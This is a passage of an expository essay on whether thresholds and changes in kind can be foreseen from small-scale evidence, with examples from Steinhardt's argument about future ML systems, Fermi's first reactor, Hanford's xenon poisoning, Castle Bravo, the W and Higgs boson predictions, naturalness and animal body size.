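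McKenzie also distinguishes novelty from abruptness. Some magnetic materials and glasses acquire new properties through a smooth crossover as they cool. Boiling is abrupt, but he considers the difference between liquid and gas one of degree, because a liquid can also become a gas smoothly. "More is different" is a claim about novelty, so it does not support the claim that some change in AI will be sudden.

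No rule for locating such changes can work in every system, either. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015), in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions*, designed grids of quantum particles that change character above a certain size. Up to that size, the lowest-energy state is an ordinary arrangement with no quantum features, but on any larger grid it is an intricate quantum state. The design relies on a hidden repeating pattern in the ordinary arrangement. In one version, the pattern repeats only every 84 squares, and a feature that appears once per repeat raises the energy. A grid up to 84 squares wide can avoid that feature, but a wider one can't, so its lowest-energy state is the quantum one.

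The threshold grid size depends on how many states each particle can take. It is 15 by 15 particles with six states and 420 by 420 with eight, and with ten the side of the grid can be 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ particles long. The energy needed to disturb the system's lowest state stays constant up to the threshold, so a physicist who might look there for a precursor would find none. In the general construction, the threshold grows faster than any computable function as the number of states rises, so no computer program could work it out for every such system.

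These grids show that a long run of consistent results from small systems can be completely misleading. But the grids are deliberate constructions, and treating them as a guide to systems in general would be what Butterfield calls the "case-study gambit", which is supporting a general conclusion with examples that are not typical. Hot nickel, for example, shows many signs of its magnetic transition before reaching it.

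Anderson was cautious about taking his argument beyond physics. Near the end of the essay he speculated about DNA, biological rhythms and specialisation, but admitted that there may be "no useful parallel" between the simple cases in physics and the complex ones in biology and culture. In *Is Complexity Physics?*, Anderson (1991) called the essay an early manifesto for the study of how complex behaviour arises from simple parts. He welcomed the new science of complexity, but worried that it might end up like General Systems Theory and other attempts at an overall structure, which he called "premature and intellectually lightweight". He thought its strength lay in specific, testable mechanisms. Some of these would apply in several fields, and researchers should not force the connection where they did not.

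### Steinhardt's argument about machine learning

Anderson's physics influenced AI in a specific way when he encouraged John Hopfield, who was developing a model of neural networks, to think of neurons as the spins in a disordered magnet. The essay's influence on arguments about future AI has been much looser. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) uses it in his blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* to argue that increases in scale will keep producing changes in kind.

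Steinhardt opens with examples from several fields. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, gives a nuclear reaction. A small molecule can't encode much information, but one as long as DNA can hold a genome. A road that carries 10,000 cars in 15 minutes might need more than an hour for 20,000. His other examples are the wetness of water and the specialised jobs that large populations can support. He calls any qualitative change that results from an increase in scale "emergence", a word that Anderson's essay does not contain, and uses "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. He counts the uranium example as sharp and specialisation as gradual. His use of "phase transition" is broader than physicists' use, since it doesn't require the change to become sharper as the number of parts grows.

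He then lists four changes in machine learning. Cheap data storage made it practical for programs to learn from examples, which he dates to about 1995. Greater computing power made large neural networks practical around 2015. In 2020, language models were found to learn a task from a few examples in their instructions. In 2021, researchers reported that small networks which had memorised their training examples could begin to answer new ones correctly after about a hundred times more training. The gaps between these dates are 20 years, five years and one year, and Steinhardt concludes that trends will break more and more often.

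Four dates are weak support for a claim about acceleration. He says in a footnote that selection bias and recency have probably affected the list, though he would still bet on more such changes. Recent surprises are easier to remember, and the items differ greatly in size, from a change in how a whole field works to the behaviour of small networks on artificial problems. The control variable also shifts, from the price of storage to computing power to the length of training. The dates also show only how the changes were spaced in time, but the argument is about scale. If a trend broke once for every thousandfold increase in computing power, breaks would come more often when computing power grew faster, even though scaling had become no more disruptive.

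In an *Appendix* to the post, Steinhardt calls extrapolation from his four historical cases "pretty sketchy" and looks to other sciences for a prior, an expectation to hold before seeing the evidence from machine learning. He finds emergence almost everywhere. A few ants wander about and starve, while a large number form a colony. A fruit fly's eye has 16,000 cells, which is close to the minimum needed to detect objects. This survey moved his views about as much as the four cases combined.

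Steinhardt's list shows that changes in kind are common, but it can't be used to estimate their frequency. Steinhardt was looking for cases where more had been different, so the list omits the many increases in scale that only produced more of the same. For example, doubling the amount of steam at the same temperature and pressure produces no new kind of behavior. To estimate how often scaling breaks a pattern, someone would have to choose the systems and patterns first, then count how many patterns broke and how many held.

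Even a reliable estimate of how often patterns fail would be little help in predicting whether a particular one will. Suppose that researchers rely on 100 regularities, and that each has an independent 5% chance of failing in the next generation of AI systems. The chance that at least one fails is more than 99%, so researchers should prepare for surprises. But each regularity, including "well-trained models remain aligned", still has a 95% chance of surviving, unless there is some specific reason to think it fragile. The general argument also doesn't establish the direction of a change in kind, which could make alignment easier.

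Steinhardt's position allows for this. *More Is Different for AI*, his summary of the series, bases its more specific predictions on thought experiments about how AI systems might fail. He uses the argument from emergence to show that the absence of a failure in today's systems is not enough to rule it out in later ones. His examples support this more modest conclusion.

In the same summary, he says his biggest disagreement with people who reason mainly from thought experiments is that he thinks empirical findings "generalize surprisingly far". One of his examples is the 2013 discovery that slight, deliberate alterations to an image can make a neural network misread it. As far as he knew in 2022, this was still true of every network, despite the qualitative changes in between. In biology, discoveries from research on viruses that infect bacteria also held for organisms with trillions of cells.

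In the appendix, Steinhardt leaves open whether machine learning will resemble biology in this respect. He also considers a comparison with economics, where findings from one setting often fail in another. He prefers biology because evolution and network training are both optimisation processes that build complex things from simple parts, and because machine learning allows fast, controlled experiments. He proposed testing the comparison by whether researchers would find robust regularities within five years (by early 2027), and whether those regularities would survive repeated qualitative changes.

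The comparison with biology is weaker for predictions about much more capable AI, because those systems don't exist yet. Biologists could check whether a finding in a virus or a bacterium also held in animals and people, but machine-learning researchers can't check a finding against a larger system until somebody builds it.

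## The first nuclear reactor and the multiplication factor

Steinhardt's first example is uranium, which starts a nuclear reaction once enough of it is packed together. This is one of the best-documented cases of scientists locating a threshold before anyone had crossed it. In late 1942, a group led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They stacked about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide in layers, and on 2 December the pile sustained a chain reaction. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that days earlier Fermi had predicted the size the pile would need to be, almost to the brick.

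### Just below and just above k = 1

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape from the pile or get absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The *multiplication factor*, k, is the average number of new fissions that one fission causes. The table shows the number of fissions in later generations, starting from 1,000, in two piles with almost the same k.

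| Generation | Fissions if k = 0.999 | Fissions if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000th | 368 | 2,717 |
| 10,000th | Fewer than 1 | 22 million |

An individual fission works the same way in both piles, and a thousand fissions in one cause, on average, only two more new fissions than a thousand in the other. But each generation multiplies the result of the one before, so one reaction dies out and the other grows until something stops it.

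A pile below the threshold still contains some neutrons, because uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own. If these splits add one neutron per generation, the total settles at 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k). That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At the threshold, k = 1, the sum grows without limit. The rising neutron count is therefore a precursor of the threshold, and its inverse falls to zero there, as the inverse susceptibility of hot nickel does at its own threshold.

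The control variable in Chicago was the size of the pile. Fissions produce neutrons throughout the volume, but neutrons escape only through the surface, so a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them. Enlarging the pile can raise k to 1 only if k would exceed 1 in an infinitely large pile of the same materials. If the materials absorb too many neutrons, k stays below 1 at any size and there is no threshold.

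At first nobody knew whether uranium and graphite would pass this test. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded, because of an experimental error, that graphite captured too many neutrons (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). His conclusion led the German programme to rely on heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and the programme had still not achieved a self-sustaining reaction when the war ended.

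### What the small piles showed

The American groups built about thirty test piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. In the most useful type, they put a neutron source near the base and measured how quickly the neutron intensity fell with height. The intensity falls more slowly when fission supplies more neutrons.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes a pile in which the intensity would in theory drop by a factor of about 2.7 every 57.8 centimetres if k for the material were exactly 1. The measured distance was 62.7 centimetres, which gave a k of 1.032 for an infinitely large pile. Purer graphite raised k to 1.039, and replacing the uranium oxide with metal raised it to about 1.07.

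These results were good evidence that a threshold existed, and they gave a rough idea of the size required. The group planned a sphere of about 75 layers. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American bomb project, describes the design as deliberately generous. The builders could not simply stack layers up to the planned size, because the pile might become critical (reach k = 1) much sooner.

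### Finding the critical layer

During construction, the group left an indium foil near the centre of the pile every night and measured its radioactivity in the morning. This activity, A, showed how many neutrons were present. Even if the material's k had been exactly 1, A would have risen in proportion to the square of the pile's radius, R, as the pile grew. Fermi therefore divided R² by A to separate the effect of multiplication from that of size alone. The quotient would stay constant if the material's k was 1, rise if k was lower, and fall if k was higher, reaching zero at the critical size.

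Since the unfinished pile was not a sphere, he used an *effective radius*, the radius of a sphere that would behave in the same way. These are some of his results:

| Layers completed | Effective radius R (cm) | Activity A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 128 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 225 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 265 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 308 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 332 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 344 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
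| 57 | 356 | Grows without limit | – |

The activity rose almost 300-fold between layers 15 and 54. It is hard to judge by eye where such a steep curve will become infinite, but much easier to see where the quotient will reach zero. The quotient fell by 11.5 per layer between layers 15 and 29, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero at about layer 49. Between layers 45 and 54 it fell by 6.7 per layer, and a line through those two points reaches zero at about layer 55. Fermi's curve through all the points reached zero at about layer 56.

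The early estimate was about seven layers too low. This error was on the safe side, because a builder who trusted the estimate would have taken precautions too early, but the method does not always err in that direction. The early layers each added about 7 centimetres to the effective radius and the late ones about 4, which made the curve flatten towards the end. If we plot the same quotient against effective radius, the points for layers 15 and 29 predict a critical radius of 363 centimetres, or about layer 59. A builder who relied on that plot alone would have crossed the threshold about three layers before expecting to.

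Repeated measurement protected the group from both kinds of error, since each new layer shortened the remaining extrapolation. Well before layer 56, they also inserted strips of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber. Once a day they carefully removed the strips to check how close the pile was to the threshold. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below the threshold.

The pile became critical at a smaller size than the small test piles had predicted, which was an error on the unsafe side. The average test result implied a critical radius of about 367 centimetres, while the pile's actual dimensions gave about 355. Fermi concluded that the tests had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. That is a tiny fraction of k, but the critical size depends on how far k for the material exceeds 1, and here the excess was only about 0.05.

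*Simulation of the CP-1 model* (2023), from France's atomic energy commission (CEA), reproduced Fermi's curve fairly well using modern nuclear data. Operators now routinely start reactors with a similar gradual approach.

### Crossing the threshold

On 2 December the group withdrew the last cadmium rod in stages. After each early step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had said it would. After the final step, in the afternoon, the count kept climbing. Fermi let the pile run for 28 minutes, and it reached a power of about half a watt. With every absorber removed, k was about 1.0006.

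At that value the intensity doubled about once a minute, slowly enough for a person to control the pile by hand. A neutron in a graphite pile lasts only about a thousandth of a second, so the intensity would have doubled in about a second if every neutron had come out at the instant of fission. It doubled more slowly because about 0.65% of the neutrons are *delayed neutrons*, which the fragments of split uranium nuclei release seconds or even a minute later. When k is only slightly above 1, the reaction can't grow without these neutrons, so their delay limits how fast it grows.

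This protection ends at a k of about 1.0065. Above that, the neutrons released immediately can sustain the reaction on their own, and the growth soon becomes far too fast for hand control. A chain reaction therefore has one threshold for growth and a second, slightly higher one for very rapid growth.

John Wheeler, a theorist who had worked on fission with Niels Bohr, said in the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)* that physicists had no right to expect delayed neutrons, and that these made all the difference to controlling the reaction. The threshold at k = 1 follows from simple arithmetic and would be the same without delayed neutrons. The experimenters could cross the threshold safely because they knew from separate experiments how fast the reaction would grow above it.

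Wheeler also recalled that the Chicago start-up did not particularly excite him, because it seemed to him a straightforward extrapolation. The measurements justified that confidence for a low-power pile, but they gave much less information about how a powerful reactor would behave.

### Xenon poisoning at Hanford

The Chicago pile never ran above about 200 watts. The chemical company DuPont built the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for bombs. Its design power was 250,000 kilowatts, over a million times the Chicago pile's maximum. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had an initial design power of only 1,000 kilowatts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *B Reactor*.

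Operators brought the B Reactor to criticality without trouble in September 1944. On 27 September they raised its power to about 9,000 kilowatts, but some hours later the reaction began to fade, and then it stopped. They could restart it after the reactor had stood idle for some hours. People on the site suggested that water had leaked into the graphite, or that boron from the river water had collected on the tubes.

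Wheeler worked out the cause from the timing. Because the reaction recovered, whatever was absorbing the neutrons must have disappeared within hours, so it was probably radioactive. Because the reaction took time to fade, the absorber must have formed from a parent substance that also lasted for hours. Iodine-135, a common fission product that decays into xenon-135, fitted this pattern. HyperPhysics' *Xenon Poisoning* gives half-lives of about 6.7 hours for the iodine and 9.2 hours for the xenon. Fermi used the two lifetimes to calculate how the operators would have had to move the control rods to compensate, and the result matched the record.

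The xenon was a surprise because it absorbed neutrons so strongly. Physicists measure a nucleus's tendency to capture neutrons in *barns*, a unit of area. Dale Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with Wheeler, gave the figures in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. The strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000 barns, and Wheeler had calculated that an unknown fission product would endanger the reactor only above about 150,000. That seemed to leave a comfortable margin, but xenon-135 measured about 3.5 million.

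Small reactors had shown no clear sign of the effect. A reactor produces xenon in proportion to its power, so the Chicago pile made far too little to notice. The Oak Ridge reactor should have shown the effect faintly, and Babcock and Wheeler went there to look for signs of an unknown absorber. But the operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to detect it. Babcock did not press them to do so because he wanted to stay on good terms with them. Decades later, he was still unsure whether he had been right.

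The reactor recovered because it had room for more fuel. The design had called for 1,500 fuel tubes, but before construction Babcock and others persuaded DuPont to provide 2,004. They argued partly that many small neutron losses kept adding up as engineers refined the design. The designers had also expected strongly absorbing fission products and allowed for them without knowing which they would be, according to the abstract of *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile*, a technical report. Some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Operators filled the spare tubes, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945.

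Xenon pushed k below 1, and the reaction died out, as the theory of the chain reaction predicted. The mistake was to assume that nothing formed at high power would reduce k by so much. Wheeler's general worry about absorbers was correct and helped to justify spare capacity, but nobody had sized that capacity for an absorber 70 times as strong as any then known.

### Lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test

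Ten years later, American weapon designers made a similar mistake with a more dangerous result. On 1 March 1954 they exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but got 15 megatons.

About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. The designers had counted on neutrons hitting the lithium-6 to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They had treated lithium-7 as almost inert, which is a good approximation for slow neutrons. But a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium and leave a neutron free to cause further reactions. Fusion of tritium with deuterium, the other heavy form of hydrogen, releases neutrons of about 14 million electronvolts,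 well above this threshold. The extra tritium fueled more fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium.

At Hanford the error had weakened the reaction, and the operators had weeks to find the cause and add fuel. Nobody had time to respond to the Bravo error, which strengthened an explosion. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The designers could not have raised the bomb's power in small steps, as Fermi had raised the pile's, but they could have tested lithium-7 with fast neutrons in a laboratory.

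## Physical theories that indicate where they fail

Physicists can sometimes calculate how wrong a theory will be in new conditions, and the equations of a few theories give an impossible result beyond a certain point. By contrast, the Castle Bravo designers' approximation for lithium-7 did not indicate the neutron energy at which it would stop working.

### Error terms and dimensionless numbers

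Newtonian mechanics gives a body's momentum as its mass times its speed. Special relativity gives a larger value, and at low speeds the Newtonian result falls short of it by a fraction of about ½v²/c², where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, a ten-thousandth of c, so Newton's formula gives a momentum that is too low by five parts in a billion. The shortfall is 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, 13% at half and 56% at nine-tenths.

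This is a crossover, and the speed at which Newton's formula fails depends on how much error the user will accept. The formula is accurate to within 1% up to about 42,000 kilometres per second, but to within one part in a million only up to about 420 kilometres per second.

However, the error term comes from relativity. Newton's equations contain no special speed to compare v with, so nobody in the eighteenth century could have worked out the error from them. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll similarly points out that nothing in Newton's theory of gravity indicated its limits in advance.

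The ratio v²/c² is a pure number, so it has the same meaning for a comet and a proton. Engineers use another pure number, the *Reynolds number*, to judge whether the flow in a pipe will be smooth or turbulent. It is the fluid's speed times its density times the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Flow in a long pipe normally stays smooth below a Reynolds number of about 2,000. Water at room temperature in a pipe two centimetres wide reaches that value at about 10 centimetres per second, and air in the same pipe reaches it at about 1.5 metres per second. An experimenter can therefore find the threshold with water and apply it to air. The equations of fluid motion show that the flow's behaviour depends on this ratio, but the figure of 2,000 comes from experiments.

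The threshold also predicts smooth flow more reliably than it predicts turbulence. When the Reynolds number in a pipe is below 2,000, disturbances in the flow die out. Above 2,000, turbulence still needs a disturbance to set it off, much as supercooled water needs a seed of ice. In experiments with glass tubes in the 1880s, Osborne Reynolds kept the flow smooth up to about 13,000 by letting the water settle first, and later experimenters reached about 100,000. An engineer can be sure of smooth flow at 1,000, but not of turbulence at 10,000 without knowing how rough the pipe is and how disturbed the fluid is when it enters.

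### Effective theories

An *effective theory* is accurate within a limited range of scales and leaves out detail from outside that range. In particle physics the scale is usually energy, and higher energies correspond to shorter distances. Weingarten (2026), in *Productive Idealizations for Scientific Understanding*, describes the *cutoff* of such a theory as the energy above which it is no longer valid.

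An early example is Hans Euler and Werner Heisenberg's 1936 description of light scattering off light, recounted in Hartmann's *Effective Field Theories, Reductionism and Scientific Explanation* (2001). Their description leaves out electrons, even though the scattering happens because two photons can briefly create an electron and its antiparticle. At low energy, the electrons affect only the size of some small extra terms in the equations for light. The leading term depends on the ratio of the photon's energy to the electron's rest energy (511,000 electronvolts), raised to the fourth power. For visible light, at about 2 electronvolts, this factor is roughly 2 × 10⁻²², so two torch beams pass straight through each other. The description breaks down as the photon energy approaches 511,000 electronvolts and the factor approaches 1, because the photons can then produce real electrons.

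Euler and Heisenberg knew the cutoff because they had started from a fuller theory that included electrons. Physicists also build effective theories without knowing the fuller one. They list the terms that the known symmetries allow and expect the omitted physics to contribute in powers of the energy divided by the cutoff. If the leading contribution depends on the square of that ratio, it changes results by about 0.01% at a hundredth of the cutoff and by about 10% at a third of the cutoff. This estimate relies on an assumption called *naturalness*, that the pure number multiplying each term is neither enormous nor tiny.

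### Fermi's theory of beta decay

In 1933 and 1934, Enrico Fermi worked out a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. He assumed that all four particles interact at a single point. The strength of the interaction is a constant, G, which experimenters obtain from decay rates. *Neutrino Physics* gives its modern value as 1.16637 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the rest energy of a proton.

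The units of G already show that the theory will have problems at high energies. A probability has no units, so G can appear in one only when multiplied by the square of an energy. This product is about 0.00001 at 1 GeV, but it grows a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in energy and reaches 1 at about 290 GeV.

Quigg and Shrock (2009), in *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs*, give the exact calculation for a collision in which a neutrino and an electron turn into a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and another neutrino. In the theory, the reaction's *amplitude* (a number whose square determines how likely the reaction is) equals GE²/(π√2), where E is the total energy. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, so the amplitude can't exceed 1.

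| Total energy of the collision | Amplitude in Fermi's theory |
|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 0.0000026 |
| 10 GeV | 0.00026 |
| 80 GeV | 0.017 |
| 300 GeV | 0.24 |
| 617 GeV | 1 |
| 1,000 GeV | 2.6 (impossible) |

Fermi's theory must therefore fail below about 620 GeV, and physicists could establish this with data from radioactive decays at a few thousandths of a GeV. The exact figure depends on the reaction and on the form of the probability limit. *Implications Of The Higgs Discovery On Physics Beyond The Standard Model* (2015) obtains 870 GeV from a different collision, and *Neutrino Physics* obtains about 1,000 GeV from another form of the limit. Each figure is an upper limit on the energy range of the same theory, so the lowest valid one is the most informative.

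Physicists concluded that Fermi's theory must fail at high energies well before they saw any sign of it failing. In April 1972, T. D. Lee wrote in *A new high-energy scale?* that there were "irrefutable reasons" to expect major changes to the theory at very high energies. His limit of about 300 GeV for each of the two colliding particles is equivalent to the 620 GeV total. The simplest remedy was a new particle, the W boson, which carries the interaction between particles so that they no longer have to meet at a point. Lee expected its mass, which physicists quote as an energy, to be below about 300 GeV. Experiments had shown only that it was above 2.5 GeV, so the upper limit was more than 100 times the lower one.

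Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson in 1983, with a mass of about 80 GeV. At that energy the amplitude in Fermi's theory is only 0.017, far below the impossible range. An observer who expected the theory to fail only as the amplitude approached 1 would have been wrong.

Measurements of G could not have determined the W's mass, because G depends on both that mass and the strength of the W's coupling to other particles. The mass equals about 123 GeV times the coupling, which is a pure number. A light W with a weak coupling can produce the same G and the same decay rates as a heavy W with a strong coupling. The actual coupling is about 0.65. If it had been 0.1, the W's mass would have been about 12 GeV, and Fermi's theory would have fit every low-energy experiment equally well.

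A better estimate of the W's mass required the successor theory, which treats the weak force and electromagnetism together. It relates the mass to G, the strength of electromagnetism, and a third number, the *mixing parameter*, which neutrino experiments can measure. In 1977 physicists used values between 0.3 and 0.4 for this parameter, which put the mass between 59 and 68 GeV. Later measurements lowered the parameter to about 0.23, which gives 78 GeV before small corrections. Kamerlingh Onnes had likewise needed a theory that covered both gas and liquid to estimate helium's critical temperature.

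The W boson also stops the growth that made Fermi's theory fail. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) compares the two calculations for a neutrino striking an electron. The *cross section*, which measures how likely the collision is, keeps rising with energy in Fermi's theory but levels off when the W is included. Part of the calculation with the W still rises slowly, as a logarithm of the energy, but this would lead to an impossible probability only at an astronomically high energy.

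T. D. Lee's second prediction in the same article was less successful. He saw "strong reasons" to expect important changes to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, because some of its calculations gave infinite answers for quantities known to be finite. One solution he discussed was a heavy particle similar to the photon but with unusual mathematical properties, but nobody has found this particle. Quantum electrodynamics became part of a larger theory, and physicists learned to handle its infinities without the heavy photon. The infinities showed that the mathematics was incomplete, but unlike the argument about Fermi's theory, they did not give an energy by which something new had to appear.

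### The Higgs boson and the 1 TeV limit

Once physicists had a theory containing the W boson, they could ask what happens when two W bosons collide. Benjamin Lee, Quigg and Thacker answered this in *Weak Interactions at Very High Energies* (1977), six years before anyone detected a W.

In the worst case, the individual contributions to such a collision grow as the fourth power of the bosons' momentum. That growth cancels because of how the theory relates the W, the photon and the Z boson, a neutral partner of the W, but growth as the square of the momentum remains. This remaining growth cancels only if the bosons can also exchange a Higgs boson, the particle associated with the mechanism that gives the W its mass. The contributions then add up to a constant at high energy, proportional to G times the square of the Higgs mass.

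The same rule about probabilities limits that constant and therefore the Higgs mass. Considering only collisions between W bosons gives a limit of about 1,230 GeV. Benjamin Lee and colleagues considered every possible pair of colliding particles and lowered the limit to about 1,000 GeV (1 TeV).

If the Higgs boson were heavier than about 1 TeV, the standard method of calculation, which starts from a simple approximation and adds smaller and smaller corrections, would stop working because the corrections would no longer be small. Actual probabilities would still never exceed 1. Weak interactions would become strong, and W bosons would be produced in bunches and form short-lived combined states, as particles subject to the strong nuclear force do at lower energies. The theory therefore predicted that experimenters would find either a Higgs boson lighter than about 1 TeV or strong interactions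 among W bosons not far above that energy.

This prediction could have been refuted even though it had two branches. Quigg and Shrock estimate that, without a Higgs, W collisions would reach the limit at about 1.74 TeV. If experimenters had studied W collisions well above that energy and found neither a Higgs nor any strong interaction, they would have refuted the reasoning behind both branches. The argument gave the builders of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN good grounds to expect a discovery of some kind.

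Physicists at the LHC announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. Its mass was about 125 GeV, which was about an eighth of the upper limit, as the W's had been. In 1977 theorists could say only that the Higgs mass was probably above about 4 GeV, so the upper limit was more than 200 times this lower estimate.

A Higgs this light also ended the series of arguments. Because its mass is well below 1 TeV, weak interactions stay weak at practically all energies, and the rule about probabilities no longer requires anything new within reach of a collider.

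### The particles that naturalness predicted

Many physicists nevertheless expected the LHC to find more than the Higgs, mainly because of naturalness. The *Standard Model*, the current theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, is generally thought to be an effective theory. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), prepared for an update of Europe's strategy for particle physics, explains that the Higgs mass is unusually sensitive to whatever lies beyond the Standard Model. Any heavier particle that interacts with the Higgs changes the square of the Higgs mass by an amount that depends on the square of the heavier particle's mass. Symmetries protect the electron and similar particles from such large changes, but the Standard Model has no known symmetry that protects the Higgs.

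Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the correction to the square of the Higgs mass is a twentieth of the square of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 TeV, the correction is about three times the observed value, which is unremarkable. At 10 TeV it is about 300 times the observed value, so some other contribution has to cancel it to within about one part in 300. If the Standard Model holds up to the energies at which quantum gravity matters, around 10¹⁹ GeV, the cancellation has to be accurate to more than 30 decimal places.

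New physics would have to appear near 1 TeV to avoid such a coincidence. One candidate was *supersymmetry*, in which every known particle has a partner whose contribution to the Higgs mass cancels its own. Another was that the Higgs is made of smaller parts, so it has no mass to correct at energies high enough to break it up.

This reasoning had worked before. *Cosmological consequences of spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2025) calls naturalness a powerful tool for discovery in the history of particle physics, but warns that it may not keep working at higher energies. The best-known success came in 1974, when Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark from the tiny difference in mass between two other particles. Experimenters found evidence of the quark later that year, at about the estimated mass.

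Naturalness has not been a successful guide at the LHC so far. *Perspectives and Questions* (2025) reports no direct sign of physics beyond the Standard Model in laboratory experiments. According to *The Super-Composite Higgs* (2026), all known solutions with new particles near the Higgs mass now need a cancellation generally finer than one part in a hundred. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026), a retrospective, describes the simplest natural solutions as unconfirmed and severely constrained, and notes that some of the people who built the field around naturalness now question it.

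The idea still has support. *The Super-Composite Higgs* points out that supersymmetry or a composite Higgs could still explain the 15 orders of magnitude between the scale of quantum gravity and a few TeV, though not the remaining factor of ten or so down to the Higgs mass. The *Physics Briefing Book* still uses naturalness to argue for future colliders. But a prediction that new particles are just beyond the LHC's reach is much weaker than the one physicists made before the LHC ran, and they can raise the expected energy again after each failed search.

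The arguments for the W and the Higgs rested on contradictions. Fermi's theory, for example, had to fail because it gave a probability above 1. This one rests only on the coincidence of a cancellation to one part in 300. To call that improbable, a physicist needs some idea of how often nature produces such values, and there is only one universe to observe. *Perspectives and Questions* similarly notes that before the LHC started, there was informed speculation about what it might find but "no guarantees", apart from whatever gave the W its mass.

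Physicists also knew of a case in which naturalness had already failed badly. The same reasoning, applied to the energy of empty space, gives a value that is 60 to 120 orders of magnitude too large, depending on the cutoff, compared with the one astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe. No generally accepted mechanism explains the difference. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* suggests that, given this much larger mismatch, the LHC's results should perhaps not have been so surprising.

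### Can an effective theory specify its own range?

Carroll argues that every effective theory includes the conditions under which it applies. Once physicists have tested it across a range of energies and interaction strengths, they can be confident it will stay accurate there, whatever they later discover beyond that range. For the Standard Model combined with Einstein's theory of gravity, he sets the boundary at 10¹¹ electronvolts (100 GeV) because experiments have covered the energies below it. This range more than covers chemistry, biology and everyday life.

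Some philosophers of physics, however, use the same framework to argue that the theory that replaces the Standard Model may not be an effective theory of the familiar kind. If the Standard Model is an effective theory with natural coefficients, physicists can estimate its cutoff in two ways, and the answers conflict. The Higgs mass points to new physics at 1 TeV on a strict standard of naturalness, or at up to about 1,000 TeV on a lenient one. But new physics should also cause small discrepancies in precise measurements at lower energies, and the lack of any persistent discrepancy points to a cutoff far above 1,000 TeV. The Standard Model therefore works better than physicists would expect from the framework.

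The two positions are compatible, because Carroll's is about energies that experiments have already covered and the other is about where new physics begins. Carroll assumes natural coefficients, but he mainly needs them not to be enormous, since an enormous coefficient could make physics at much higher energies matter at everyday ones. So far, the coefficients that have violated naturalness, the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space, have been far too small rather than too large. These failures do little to weaken his confidence about the tested range, and they give physicists little help in deciding how large the next collider should be.

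## Thresholds in biology

Some biological thresholds are almost as secure as those in physics because they follow from geometry or simple counting, though few theories in biology are as exact as the one that predicted the mass of the W boson. Other thresholds depend on a model of how organisms compete or cooperate, and biologists can disagree about where these lie or whether they exist.

### Body size

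Galileo noticed that a large beam shatters in a fall that a small one survives, and explained why in *Two New Sciences* (1638). Haldane (1928), in *On Being the Right Size*, applied the same reasoning to a giant 60 feet tall, who is ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man. Weight depends on volume, so the giant weighs a thousand times as much. The strength of a bone depends on its cross-section, which is only a hundred times as large, so each square inch of the giant's bone carries ten times the load. Haldane estimated that a human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a person's weight, so the giant would break his thighs at every step.

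The stress on the bones rises smoothly, in proportion to height. A threshold appears only when someone compares that stress with the measured strength of bone. For a fixed design, the threshold is sharp. Galileo proved that among beams of the same shape and material, exactly one size can only just support its own weight. Any larger beam breaks, and any smaller one can carry extra load.

Animals can vary in design, however, and Galileo listed several ways around the limit. A giant could have bones made of a stronger material, or so thick that he would look monstrous. By Galileo's rule, a beam that carries only its own weight must be nine times as thick to be three times as long. An animal can also live in water, which supports its weight, as whales do.

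*Where Have All the Giants Gone?* (Dick and Clemente, 2017) reviews how the stress on land animals' bones changes with body size. A 300-kilogram animal weighs 7,500 times as much as a 0.04-kilogram one, so its bones should be under about 20 times as much stress if the two had the same shape and posture. But across this range, the peak stress on a moving animal's bones stays between a tenth and a half of the stress that would break them.

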